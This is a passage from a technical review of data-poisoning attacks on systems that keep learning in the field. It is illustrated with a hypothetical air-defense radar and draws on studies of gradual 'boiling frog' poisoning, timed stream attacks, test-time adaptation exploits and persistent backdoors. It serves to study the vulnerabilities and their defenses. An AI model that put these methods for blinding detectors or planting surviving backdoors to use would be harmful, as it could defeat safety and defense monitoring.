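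With $\alpha$ at 0.5%, an enemy with a 10% share can move the average at most 0.117 radii instead of 0.111, so the rule restores nearly all of the original guarantee. It also keeps the enemy from reaching distant targets. The proof assumes that clean data is symmetric around the original center, so at least half of it falls outside the boundary once the average has moved by more than one radius. Any reasonable limit on false alarms would therefore stop the attack long before it reached a target three radii away, whatever the enemy's share.

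To apply the rule, a system has to know which of the observations it rejected were harmless. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. A delay that long removes much of the reason for learning during a mission. The system could instead carry trusted observations from before the mission, but a change in the weather might then look like an attack. The rule is useless for the radar sensor, because a stored level that is too high produces fewer false alarms.

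### What forgetting costs and gains

A genuine change in the background moves the average in the same way as an attack. Suppose a new season permanently shifts the normal level of returns by a small amount. A sensor with a window of 1,000 covers 90% of the shift after about 2,300 new returns, however long it has been running. A sensor with unlimited memory needs 9,000 new returns if it holds 1,000 when the season changes, and 900,000 if it holds 100,000, by which time the season has probably changed again.

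The sensor with 100,000 stored returns is also much harder to poison. An enemy that controlled all new data would need about 639,000 false returns to move it two radii. But the same memory keeps the sensor from adapting to changes in the weather. Kloft and Laskov regard unlimited memory as impractical for this reason and suggest a large fixed window as a compromise. However, making the window ten times as long slows both the attack and the adaptation tenfold, so no window length favors real changes over false ones.

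If 70% of the data is clean, an enemy who supplies the other 30% can't hide the strike aircraft from the fixed-margin sensor with a steady stream of false returns, even if the sensor's window is short enough to follow the weather closely. The trade-off between following the weather and resisting false data is therefore worst where the enemy supplies most of the data. At a share of 75%, a sensor with a window of 1,000 stops detecting the aircraft after 4,400 returns, while one with unlimited memory and the same starting data lasts for about 80,000.

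### How large the enemy's share might be

Kloft and Laskov note that the realistic value of $\nu$ depends on the application. They argue that an attacker could find it too expensive to match even a modest fraction of the traffic on a busy website. The military cases below are inferred from what different systems observe, not from battlefield measurements.

A system that learns terrain, sea state or weather probably gets most of its data from sources the enemy can't control. An enemy can't move a hillside, and would need a great many transmitters to imitate rain across a whole sector. The enemy may well control under 1% of the returns a radar receives in a day, which would limit the expected displacement of a single overall average to about a hundredth of a radius.

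But false observations that make up a small share of the radar's data can still make up a large share in the cells that matter. The air-defense sensor keeps a separate level for each cell, so an enemy that wants to open one corridor needs a high share only in that corridor's cells. A hovering drone or a steady jammer can dominate a cell for hours.

For a system that learns what enemy equipment looks like, the share of observations the enemy controls could approach 100%, because the enemy builds the drones, chooses their speed and reflectors, and decides which ones fly. Even if only decoys count as false, the reported proportions of 40% to 50% in Russian swarms would limit how far the system can be moved to between 0.67 and 1 radius. The genuine attack drones offer limited protection, since the enemy can also change how they fly. The defender's clean examples have to come from other sources,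 such as captured equipment, wreckage and intelligence.

### Tests on web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of requests to web servers at a German research institute and kept a sample of 2,950. They also generated 69 attacks from 20 real exploits, which are inputs that exploit a flaw in a program. Their detector counted short sequences of characters in each request and compared the counts with the average for normal requests.

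The first test gave the attacker full control of new data and used the detector that deletes the most similar stored observation. The detector started with 250 normal requests. The attacker could make it accept an exploit after replacing a number of requests equal to 2% to 35% of the original set. The average moved in proportion to the number of false requests, as predicted, but only about half as fast as the simple formula gives.

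The speed was probably lower because the ideal false point is hard to build. Not every combination of character counts corresponds to a possible request, and there is no known fast general method for finding the best approximation. The attacker in the experiment therefore stitched together pieces of normal requests. An enemy facing a radar has a similar problem, since an aircraft can't produce every combination of speed, path and echo. The formulas assume that every combination is possible, which makes them pessimistic for the defender.

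All 20 exploits lay so close to the boundary that the average had to move only 0.06 to 0.18 radii for the detector to accept them, compared with two radii in the sensor example. The attacker had to supply 5.5% of traffic for the nearest exploit and 15.2% for the farthest. Simulated attacks on a detector that fades out its past data evenly confirmed both figures. Attacks using the nearest exploit succeeded at 6% of traffic and failed at 4.5%, while those using the farthest succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

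The theorem and the experiment agree unusually closely, although the clean requests all came from one fixed sample and did not drift as real traffic does. The result also shows why the two-thirds figure for the strike aircraft is not reassuring by itself. The required share is $D/(1+D)$, so a target that the detector only just rejects needs very little poisoning. An enemy that can reduce its aircraft's echo from 40 to 22 needs a share of about 17%.

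### Boiling the frog

An average is easy to analyze because an attacker has only one thing to move. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes attacks on a more complicated detector, which monitored traffic on a backbone network, the high-capacity links that join regional networks. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns along which data varies most. It treated variation along those patterns as normal and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic did not fit them. Each week it learned new patterns from the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged. Nobody reviewed the new version, so it had the main weakness of in-mission learning even though it updated weekly.

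The attacker planned to flood a victim with traffic along one route without setting off the alarm. It first added traffic to that route, but only when the route was already busier than average. This exaggerated the normal peaks, so the detector learned that large swings on the route were ordinary. When an attacker that could see only the load on its own link raised average traffic by 10% for one week, the proportion of floods that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%. For an attacker with full knowledge of the network, including its future traffic, the proportion was 38%.

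Because a sudden 10% rise might attract attention, the team also tried an attack that starts small and grows each week. They named it "boiling frog" after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heating water. Each week's false traffic only has to pass a detector that the previous week's false traffic has already shifted, just as each false point in Kloft and Laskov's attack uses the boundary that the last one moved. German jammers used the same gradual approach against British radar in February 1942.

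Nelson reports that when the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. To achieve the same in a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic suddenly by about 18%. At 15% a week, the detector missed more than 70% of the floods after three weeks, and even at 2% a week, it missed more than half after ten weeks. In the slower attacks, the detector removed only about 5% of the false traffic from its training data. In the 15% attack, it removed much more at first, but dropped to the same low rate after about a month as the poisoning took effect.

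These multi-week figures come from traffic the team simulated using a model of a real network, with no long-term change from week to week. The team had six months of real data, but it varied so much that the detector often worked badly the following week even without an attack. They argued that steady traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. That seems right for this detector, but the simulation doesn't show how well an attacker could plan a ten-week increase on a real network, where the normal level might shift by more than 2% in a week by itself.

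The team also built a replacement, called Antidote, that uses medians and similar statistics that extreme values affect less. After ten weeks of the 1% and 2% attacks, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods. Against the faster attacks, its miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell as it began to detect and discard more of the false traffic. Under the slowest attacks, its miss rate kept rising gradually, although it seemed to level off eventually. Without poisoning, Antidote was slightly less accurate than the original detector.

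Slow poisoning does not always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on detectors for industrial control systems, which compare sensor signals with the output of a neural network that keeps learning. The false signals moved in small steps from the normal signal to the one the attacker wanted the detector to accept. Small attacks succeeded, but larger ones always caused an alarm, either on one of the false signals or on clean data that the experimenters used as a check. At one of the locations tested, neither of the two attack methods could get the detector to accept any significant attack when it examined many short, overlapping stretches of the signal instead of one long sequence.

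Overlap between stretches of data probably makes the attacker's task harder, because each false value appears in several stretches and has to look normal in all of them. But the stored background level in a radar cell is a single number, which the enemy can raise without disturbing anything else the sensor checks.

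## Choosing what to show a learning classifier, and when

The order in which observations arrive affects a classifier that learns by online gradient descent, but not a system that averages everything it has accepted. Each example changes the classifier's model, and the size of the next step depends on how wrong the changed model is about the next example. The same examples in a different order can therefore produce a different model, so an attacker can choose when to send false data as well as what to send.

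### Six wrong labels

Suppose the classifier in the hypothetical air-defense sensor uses a single measurement, $x$, and a single weight, $w$. It labels an object hostile (+1) when $wx$ is positive and harmless (−1) when $wx$ is negative. It learns with the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-ywx})$, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Without a regularizer, one step of learning is

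$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{y_t x_t}{1+e^{\,y_t w_t x_t}}$$

Suppose the weight starts at 2, the step size is 0.5 and every enemy drone has $x = 1$. The classifier at first gives each drone an 88% probability of being hostile. The enemy then flies six drones across the sector without attacking, so the automatic labeling rule marks each one harmless.

| False examples so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
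|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.12 | −0.14 |
| Probability of "hostile" | 88% | 83% | 76% | 68% | 60% | 53% | 46% |

After the sixth flight, the classifier labels the drone harmless. A crew that counted only wrong decisions would have noticed nothing until then, because the label stayed correct while the weight fell from 2 to 0.12. The falling probability would have given some warning.

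One clean example, a drone correctly labeled hostile, raises the weight from −0.14 to 0.13 and restores the correct decision, although it takes 17 such examples to bring the weight back to 2. If the same clean example had arrived before the six false ones, it would have raised the weight only from 2 to 2.06, because the classifier's output for it was already nearly correct. The false examples would then have lowered the weight to −0.11. The order of the same seven examples therefore determines whether the classifier ends up right or wrong. An enemy with six flights available would want them to be the last thing the sensor records before the attack.

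### Searching for the most damaging changes

Wang and Chaudhuri turn the attacker's choice into an optimization problem. The attacker starts with the original stream of $T$ examples, $S_{\text{train}}$, and may replace up to $K$ of them to produce a new stream $S$:

$$\max_{S}\; f(w_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S \setminus S_{\text{train}}| \le K$$

Here $w_T$ is the final model and $f$ measures the harm, such as the proportion of objects the model misclassifies. An attacker that wants to damage the model at every step maximizes the sum $f(w_1) + \dots + f(w_T)$ instead. The learner limits every measurement to between −1 and 1, so the attacker cannot succeed with a single extremely large value.

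The attacker in their method changes only the measurements. This doesn't weaken the attack, because the update depends on the product of label and measurement. In the example above, an object with $x = -1$ that the sensor labels hostile lowers the weight as much as one with $x = 1$ that it labels harmless. An enemy that can't influence the labels could therefore send a drone that looks like the opposite of its usual ones and have it attack, so that the damaging label is correct. The symmetry is exact only for a linear classifier like this one.

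A change to an early example reaches the final model only through all the updates in between. The chain rule of calculus traces its influence by multiplying the effects of the separate steps:

$$\text{influence of } x_i \text{ on the harm} = g\;A_{T-1}\,A_{T-2}\cdots A_{i+1}\;b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the effect of a small change in $x_i$ on the weights just after the update on that example, and $g$ is the effect of the final weights on the harm. $A_t$ is the fraction of a small change in the weights that remains after update $t$. For the first of the six drones, these factors are 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.88, with a product of 0.58. If the first drone had lowered the weight by an extra 0.01, the final weight would have been about 0.006 lower, compared with the full 0.01 for the sixth drone. Wang and Chaudhuri calculate the influence of every example in a single pass by working backward from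 the end of the stream and reusing the shared factors.

The attacker still has to decide which examples to change. There are more than $10^{55}$ ways to pick 40 examples from a stream of 400, so nobody can try them all. Wang and Chaudhuri use three shortcuts:

- The incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever single example has the largest influence at that moment.
- The interval attack changes a block of consecutive examples and looks for the best place in the stream to put it.
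- Teach-and-reinforce spends part of the budget on the opening examples, to teach the learner the wrong lesson, and spaces the rest evenly through the remaining stream to keep the lesson in place.

### Early or late in the stream

The attacks were tested against linear classifiers on four datasets: artificial points from two overlapping clusters, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam and legitimate e-mail. Each stream had 400 examples. The learner started from a classifier already trained on separate data and was more than 90% accurate without an attack. Its learning rate stayed constant, decayed slowly (in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$) or decayed fast ($1/t$).

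On every dataset except the artificial one, the attacks designed for a stream did more damage than simply reversing labels. They also beat an older method that computes good false examples but puts them at random positions. The incremental and interval attacks concentrated their changes as follows:

| Learning rate | To damage the final model | To damage all models along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Fast decay | Start of the stream | Start |
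| Slow decay | End | Start, or spread out in some cases |
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out in some cases |

With a constant learning rate, later updates weaken the effect of early examples, so an attacker who cares only about the final model waits. An attacker who wants damage throughout starts early, because a model that goes wrong at step 10 can stay wrong for the next 390 steps. Teach-and-reinforce was the best method overall for causing damage throughout. When the learning rate decayed slowly, it usually did best with no initial burst of changes on the two image datasets, and with three quarters of its changes at the start on the spam and artificial data.

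All three attacks worked better against fast decay than against the other schedules. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect this is because the model then depends on a few early examples. The first 10 of 400 examples receive 45% of the total step length under fast decay, 13% under slow decay and 2.5% under a constant rate, which supports their explanation. They suggest using an average of recent models instead of the latest one, but did not test this.

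A designer is unlikely to make the learning rate decay quickly if the system has to follow changing weather, because the system would soon stop adapting. If the rate is constant, the most dangerous false data is probably the data that arrives shortly before the strike. But if the system returns to a high rate at every restart, the first minutes of each mission are also valuable to the enemy.

### Poisoning as a control problem

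Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, drop Wang and Chaudhuri's assumption that the attacker knows the whole stream in advance. They treat poisoning as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by repeatedly measuring its state and correcting it, as an autopilot does. At each step their attacker sees the learner's current model and the observation $x_t$ that is about to reach it, and may replace that observation with another, $a_t$. It tries to minimize

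$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\left[\lambda\,h(w_t) + c(x_t, a_t)\right]$$

The term $h$ grows as the model gets farther from the one the attacker wants, and $c$ grows with the size of the alteration. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives $h$ relative to $c$, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later terms a little less weight.

The attacker uses the observations it has already seen to predict one plausible continuation of the stream. It plans dozens of alterations for that continuation, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next real observation arrives. Engineers call this method model predictive control and use it in cars, aircraft and oil refining.

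In one test the learner tracked the centers of two clusters of points, at −1 and +1. Its estimates began at −2 and +2, and clean data would have pulled them inward. The attacker wanted to push them outward to −3 and +3. Over 500 observations, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 1,265 with the planning attack. An attacker that had the whole data stream in advance reached 1,256, so not knowing future data raised the planning attack's total by less than 1%. A second version of the attack, which learned its strategy by trial and error, reached 1,267.

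A greedy attacker, which minimized only the cost of the current step, did little better than no attack, at 3,372. It altered each observation slightly and never moved the model far. The planners made large alterations at the start to drive the model to the target, then small ones to hold it there. In several tests on real data, their running total was worse than with no attack for about the first 50 of 300 rounds, and better afterward.

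In ten tests on real data, the planner matched the all-knowing attacker in all seven cases where it could look 80 steps ahead. It did worse in the other three, where limits on computing time let it look only 20 steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the attacker's loss from misjudging the data grows at most in proportion to the error in its estimate. In a simple case, quadrupling the number of observations the attacker collects beforehand halves the bound on that loss.

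So an attacker can do almost as well without foresight, but the one tested still has a great deal of access. It sees all the data the learner receives, knows the learner's starting weights, and can alter any observation if it accepts the penalty. An enemy facing the air-defense sensor would have far less access. The tests also assume that the underlying conditions stay the same, in which case a system would have little reason to learn in the field.

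### The point at which a learner gives way

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) works out, for a simple case, how much poisoning it takes to overturn a classifier permanently. In the analysis, a "teacher" represents the environment and supplies correct labels to a "student," the learner. Before the labels reach the student, the attacker shifts them toward those of a model it prefers. The constant $C$ is the penalty the attacker places on altering labels, so a low $C$ means a strong attack.

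For a linear student that learns from very large batches (groups of examples that it processes together), the best attack eventually moves the student a fraction

$$d = \frac{1}{1+C}$$

of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target. This changes smoothly with $C$, but accuracy does not. If the target is the exact opposite of the teacher, the student's weights end up at $1-2d$ times the correct ones. At $d = 0.4$ they have shrunk to a fifth of their proper size and every decision is still right. At $d = 0.6$ they are a fifth of their proper size with the opposite sign, and every decision is wrong. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to zero as $C$ passes 1. The same thing happens between the fifth and sixth drones in the earlier example.

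Small batches make the student easier to mislead when the attacker has to apply the same alteration to a whole batch, because it can fit that alteration closely to one example but only roughly to many. At $C = 1$, the average student moves 75% of the way to the target with batches of one, 55% with batches of ten and 50% with very large ones. If the attacker can alter each label separately, the figure is 75% at any batch size.

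Clean data helps, as it does for a system that keeps an average. If the attacker reaches only a share $\nu$ of each large batch, the distance becomes $\nu/(\nu + C)$, so with a 30% share accuracy collapses only when $C$ is below 0.3. Even this result assumes that the attacker can exaggerate labels beyond its target, which is impossible when the only labels are "hostile" and "harmless." If the attacker can only reverse labels, the paper's equations give a distance of $d = \nu$, and the attacker needs more than half of the labels to overturn the classifier permanently. A run of six can still overturn it briefly, as the drones did.

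Margiotta and colleagues found that greedy attacks came close to all-knowing ones. Their greedy attacker differs from the one used by Zhang and colleagues, whose findings seem to conflict with theirs. Margiotta's team multiplied the benefit at the next step by a large factor, about 50 in their simplest setting, to represent all the steps after it. A greedy attacker that knows roughly how long the learner's memory lasts apparently doesn't need to plan in detail.

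Margiotta's team then tried greedy attacks on neural networks that classified handwritten digits or told cats from dogs, and accuracy again collapsed once the attack exceeded a critical strength. These runs lasted up to 100,000 batches, and the figures describe where the learner eventually settles, so they don't show what an enemy could achieve in one night. The learners also had no defenses, and the team did not study data that drifts over time.

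### Models that adjust to each batch

All the learners discussed so far need a label for each example. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself without labels to the inputs it is classifying, usually a batch at a time. *ADA*, a paper by Rifat, De Lucia and colleagues with co-authors from US Army and Air Force research laboratories, describes this method as a promising remedy for neural networks that classify radio signals and lose accuracy in tactical use as the radio channel changes.

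Many of these methods recompute the averages that a network uses to put its internal measurements on a common scale. For instance, pictures taken in fog are all pale, and subtracting the batch's average removes much of the paleness. But the result for each input then depends on the other inputs in the batch.

Suppose a sensor flags an object when its echo is more than 5 units above the average of its batch. A batch contains nine birds with echoes of 10 and one drone with an echo of 20. The average is 11, so the sensor flags the drone. If three decoys with echoes of 50 replace three of the birds, the average rises to 23, and the sensor flags the decoys but misses the drone, whose echo is still 20.

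*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed the same effect in image classifiers. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded with noise, blur and simulated weather, 10 crafted pictures in a batch of 200 made the model give an untouched picture the attacker's chosen label in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. With 20 crafted pictures, the error rate on all the untouched pictures rose from 43–48% to 70–79%. The attack was weaker on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures in ten classes. There, the attacker succeeded only about a quarter of the time with 10 crafted pictures and needed 40 to pass 80%.

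Crafted pictures don't have to look strange. When Wu and colleagues disguised the alterations as snow or fog, attacks using 20 pictures still succeeded in 64% to 84% of trials. However, the attacker knew the model's current weights and could see every other picture in the batch. Most of the damage came from the shared averages, so it lasted only as long as the batch, which puts the attack on the border between poisoning and evasion.

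In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) tested an attacker that knew the adaptation method but could not see the model's weights or outputs. The attacker trained a substitute model on similar data, crafted inputs that misled it, and sent them to the target. One of the targeted methods rotates each new picture and trains the network to recognize the rotation, which is meant to keep its grasp of shapes up to date. Ten pictures crafted to disrupt this training cut accuracy on the main task from 76.20% to 41.83%. When poisoned pictures made up a tenth of the stream, accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points. Another method keeps a running average of the network's internal measurements. Pictures with random noise were enough to attack it, so the attacker needed no substitute model.

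### The same attacks under realistic limits

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that the early papers overstated the danger, because Wu's attacker reads other people's inputs and Cong's delivers all its poisoned data before the ordinary stream begins. The attacker in Su's study knows only the original model and the responses to its own inputs, and its poisoned data arrives mixed in with everyone else's. The table gives error rates on three sets of heavily degraded pictures, first without an attack and then under the most damaging attack that spreads poisoned data evenly through the stream. A frozen model has only one figure because poisoning can't change it.

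| Model | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.8% | 46.2% | 82.1% |
| TENT | 19.7% → 73.9% | 60.3% → 92.1% | 63.5% → 78.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% → 26.8% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% → 18.3% | 32.1% → 32.8% | 63.0% → 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% → 19.1% | 29.1% → 32.3% | 53.4% → 59.9% |

TENT adjusts its weights to make its predictions on each batch more confident, whether or not they are right, and an attacker can easily exploit that. CoTTA and ROID use a slowly moving average of past weights, so a single bad batch has little effect. Su and colleagues conclude that adapting models are more robust than earlier papers had suggested, which is true of CoTTA and ROID but hardly of TENT.

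Surprisingly, every adapting model in the table made fewer errors on ImageNet-C under the worst attack than the frozen model made without an attack. CoTTA and ROID did so on all three datasets. These tests favor adaptation, though, because they use the most severe level of degradation, where a frozen model does badly. In Cong's experiments, one frozen classifier correctly classified about 93% of ordinary pictures and 65% of heavily fogged ones. If field conditions stay close to the training data, adaptation improves accuracy much less, but an attacker can still do just as much damage.

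Timing mattered here too, but only a little. On the two CIFAR datasets, poison in consecutive bursts usually did more damage than poison spread evenly through the stream, by at most 2.5 percentage points on average across the methods.

Later attacks have needed less information. *R.I.P* (2024) describes one that ruins a model's performance on at least one category without access to the model's weights, its training data or other users' inputs. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat et al., 2025) describes one that an attacker can use without knowing the correct labels of the inputs. This attack was about as effective as earlier ones, and in some cases raised the error rate on CIFAR10-C by over 4% more than they did.

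*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes the most selective attack so far. The attacker has a copy of the original model but doesn't know the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's inputs. The attacker's crafted pictures cause the model to misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern, while the mix of labels on everything else stays close to normal. With the wave pattern on CIFAR-10-C, about 91% of triggered pictures received the attacker's chosen label, compared with about 3% without an attack. Averaging the weights over time, as CoTTA does, cut this to about 14%, but simple changes to the crafted pictures, such as blurring and cropping, raised it to 41%.

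Unlike an ordinary backdoor, Nguyen and Nguyen's attack works only while the attacker's inputs share a batch with the triggered one. A strike aircraft flying among its own decoys would meet that condition if the air-defense sensor processed everything in a scan together. Ten decoys among 200 tracked objects would make up 5% of the batch, the same share as in Wu's experiment. But all of these attackers changed digital pictures pixel by pixel, and nobody in these studies tried to produce the same changes with a real aircraft and radar.

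## Damage that stays hidden or spreads

An attacker can damage how a learning sensor will react to its next update, or to an input nobody has tried, while its recent results stay close to normal. Those results cover only inputs the sensor has already processed, so they are weak evidence of how it will react in either case. Crews usually judge a sensor by its recent results, however, so its latest updates look harmless if it still detects drones and ignores birds.

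### One ordinary batch

In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to sort small pictures into ten classes until it was right 83.38% of the time. An attacker then interfered with the learning for 1,000 updates, and accuracy fell to 82.09%, which a monitor would probably take for normal variation. After the network learned from one more batch of 100 pictures, which nobody had tampered with, accuracy fell to 27.66%. With the same cap on update size, a poisoned batch without the earlier interference cut accuracy only to 72.07%.

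A correct batch can do this because two models can give identical answers to every input and still react differently to the next lesson. Suppose the classifier in the hypothetical air-defense sensor computes a suspicion score in two stages, as a very small neural network would. It multiplies a measurement $x$ by $a$, then multiplies the result by $b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, an object with $x = 1$ scores 2. With $a = 20$ and $b = 0.1$ it also scores 2, and the two versions agree on every other object too, so no test on recorded data can tell them apart. Now a correct example arrives for which the score should have been 2.5. Each version takes one step of online gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss:

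| Version | Score before | $a$ and $b$ after the step | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$, $b = 2$ | 2 | 1.10 and 2.05 | 2.26 |
| $a = 20$, $b = 0.1$ | 2 | 20.005 and 1.10 | 22.0 |

In this example the step has the right direction and goes much too far. Pang and colleagues looked for a state in which the direction is wrong as well. If $L$ is the error on a set of test pictures, one step of learning changes it approximately as follows:

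$$L(w_{T+1}) \approx L(w_T) - \eta\; g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{batch}}$$

Here $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the error on the test pictures and $g_{\text{batch}}$ is the gradient on the incoming batch. In a healthy model the two point in similar directions, so their product is positive and learning from the batch reduces the error on the test pictures. During the preparation, the attacker steers the parameters to make this product as negative as possible while keeping $L(w_T)$ within a set tolerance of its old value. A constant sets the balance in each preparatory update between keeping accuracy up and making the last batch destructive.

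The preparation came after 20,000 clean updates, so the attacker had influenced less than 5% of the model's training, but it had extraordinary access. The fall to 27.66% comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker rewrote the numerical updates that participants sent in, saw the model's state throughout, and planned around one particular final batch. In a second set of tests, the attacker could only alter the training pictures, which is closer to what an enemy in front of a sensor can do. The final batch then lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points when the attacker could alter every picture during the preparation, and by 2 to 6 points when it could alter a tenth of them.

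A drop of a few points in one step is much less dramatic, but it weakens an obvious remedy. A crew that notices the collapse and restores the copy saved just before it gets back a model with good accuracy that may still be primed to fail. To be safe they would have to go back to a copy from before the preparation, and accuracy gives them little help in finding it. (Anomaly detectors were also less likely to flag the preparatory pictures than the pictures from a direct attack.)

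### What a continual learner can lose

Continual learning means training one model on a succession of tasks or conditions while trying to keep what it learned before. A network trained only on new data tends to overwrite its old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some methods counter this by penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, while others replay stored examples of the old tasks alongside the new ones. With either approach, the designer has to limit how strongly old skills are protected, because too much protection stops the model from learning anything new.

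An enemy can make the sensor forget a drone it recognized last spring, or stop it from learning to recognize one that will arrive next month. The enemy can also plant a backdoor early and hope that the methods used to preserve old skills will preserve the backdoor too.

An attacker needs surprisingly little access to make a model forget earlier tasks or to block it from learning later ones. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees only the data for one task, without access to the model or knowledge of the other tasks. The attacker degrades the pictures with blur or other standard corruptions and leaves every label correct. When a model learned the tasks in sequence, the corrupted pictures lowered accuracy on both earlier and later tasks, because no clean data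 from the other classes was present to counteract the corruption. The same pictures did not hurt the other classes when the team trained a model on all classes at once.

One version of the attack blurs the images in only half of the classes. The model can then use blur to tell the classes apart, so it learns less about their shapes. An enemy might get a similar effect by covering its tanks, but not its trucks, with smoke. The tanks would still be labeled correctly, so a check of the labels would not reveal the attack.

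Pawlak and colleagues also point out that a supplier who provides a small share of the whole data stream can still provide all the data for a small task. Many defenses assume that only a small part of the training data is poisoned, but that assumption would be wrong for a day or sector in which the enemy supplied all the data.

### Blocking a lesson in advance

In *Catastrophic Learning* (August 2026), Kluss and Bunzel tested "learning blockers", attacks meant to stop a model from learning something it has not met yet. Their models learned ten classes one after another, either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small color pictures (CIFAR-10). They ran 4,480 simulations, with and without attacks, on three learning methods.

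| Change to the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Give all examples of an earlier class the label of a later class | Accuracy on the later class fell by up to 62% on digits and up to 40% on color pictures |
| Put pictures of a later class under an earlier class's label | Accuracy on the later class fell by up to 60% on digits; on color pictures the effect varied by method, and forgetting rose by up to about 25% |
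| Slightly alter the pictures of the class just before the target | Weak and mixed, with some later classes learned better than without the attack |
| Slightly alter the target class's own pictures | Accuracy on that class fell close to zero in most cases |

The crude attacks worked, but the subtle ones mostly failed unless the attacker could reach the data it wanted the model not to learn. The subtle attacks also required a copy of the model, which the crude ones did not. However, the crude attacks replaced the labels or pictures of a whole class, which a person checking a few examples would notice at once. Kluss and Bunzel tried only one order of classes, so some of the variation may come from which classes happened to be next to each other.

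But a reviewer might not notice the battlefield equivalent. If the enemy flies unarmed drones and arms them later, as with the Gerberas, every "harmless" label is correct when it is applied. Like the models in the second row of the table, the sensor has in effect received pictures of a future class under an existing label, and it must later learn a different label for them. On the digits, this attack did most damage when the model learned the false lesson first and the target last. If the same holds for a sensor, the unarmed flights would be most useful to the enemy early on, long before it needs the result.

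### A few attacks or a steady supply

In the long run, how often the enemy can poison the data stream matters more than how severely it poisons the data each time. Hu and Duan derived this result in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (June 2026) for learners that penalize changes to old parameters. They asked whether a defender can guarantee that the model's excess risk, meaning how much worse it does than the best possible model, shrinks toward zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows. An attack is infrequent if the enemy poisons a fixed number of tasks, however long the learning continues, and frequent if it poisons a steady proportion of them.

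| Frequency | Size of each alteration | Pushes in a consistent direction? | Can the defender guarantee recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Limited | Yes | No |
| Frequent | Unlimited | Yes or no | No |
| Infrequent | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes, with a check on each update |
| Frequent | Limited | No | Yes |

The reason for the first row is that, if a steady proportion of tasks all push the same way, the learner has no statistical way to tell the attack from a real change in the world. A rule strict enough to keep out the attack would also keep out real changes.

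The same is true of a running average with unlimited memory, which gradually dilutes a burst of false observations but never recovers if a steady share of its observations are false.

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan compare each model update with the one before it in a way that cancels the influence of everything earlier. When the mismatch is unusually large, the system discards both updates, since it can't tell which of the two was bad. With $K$ poisoned tasks, their bound on the excess risk is proportional to

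$$\frac{K^2}{T}$$

so an enemy that doubles the number of poisoned tasks forces the defender to collect four times as many tasks for the same guarantee.

In tests on two sets of pictures, with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned at random, the check flagged all the attacks. On one set (CIFAR-100), test accuracy stayed "deceptively stable" under attack and did not show which tasks were bad. A learner that replayed old examples coped better with these occasional attacks than one that only penalized changes, but it did worse under frequent attacks.

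The proof for infrequent attacks covers linear regression with poisoned labels and assumes that one fixed relationship underlies all the tasks. Systems learn in the field because that relationship changes, so the guarantee is weakest where an army would most want it. The negative result shows only that, in some situations, no learner in this family is guaranteed to recover from frequent attacks. But an enemy that sends similar decoys in every raid poisons a steady proportion of tasks in a consistent direction, which is the case in the first row of the table.

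### Whether a backdoor survives later updates

Ordinary backdoors tend to fade as a model keeps learning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known types in an image classifier during its first task, and all of them failed after two or three more tasks. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar decay over 35 tasks for eight attacks on models that learn from networks of linked items. Frequent updates would be an easy defense if all backdoors faded this way.

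However, attackers can design a backdoor to survive clean training. As with the sudden collapse, this depends on the gradients. A clean update changes the error on the backdoor task by roughly $-\eta\, g_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$, so it erodes the backdoor if the two gradients conflict and maintains it if they point the same way.

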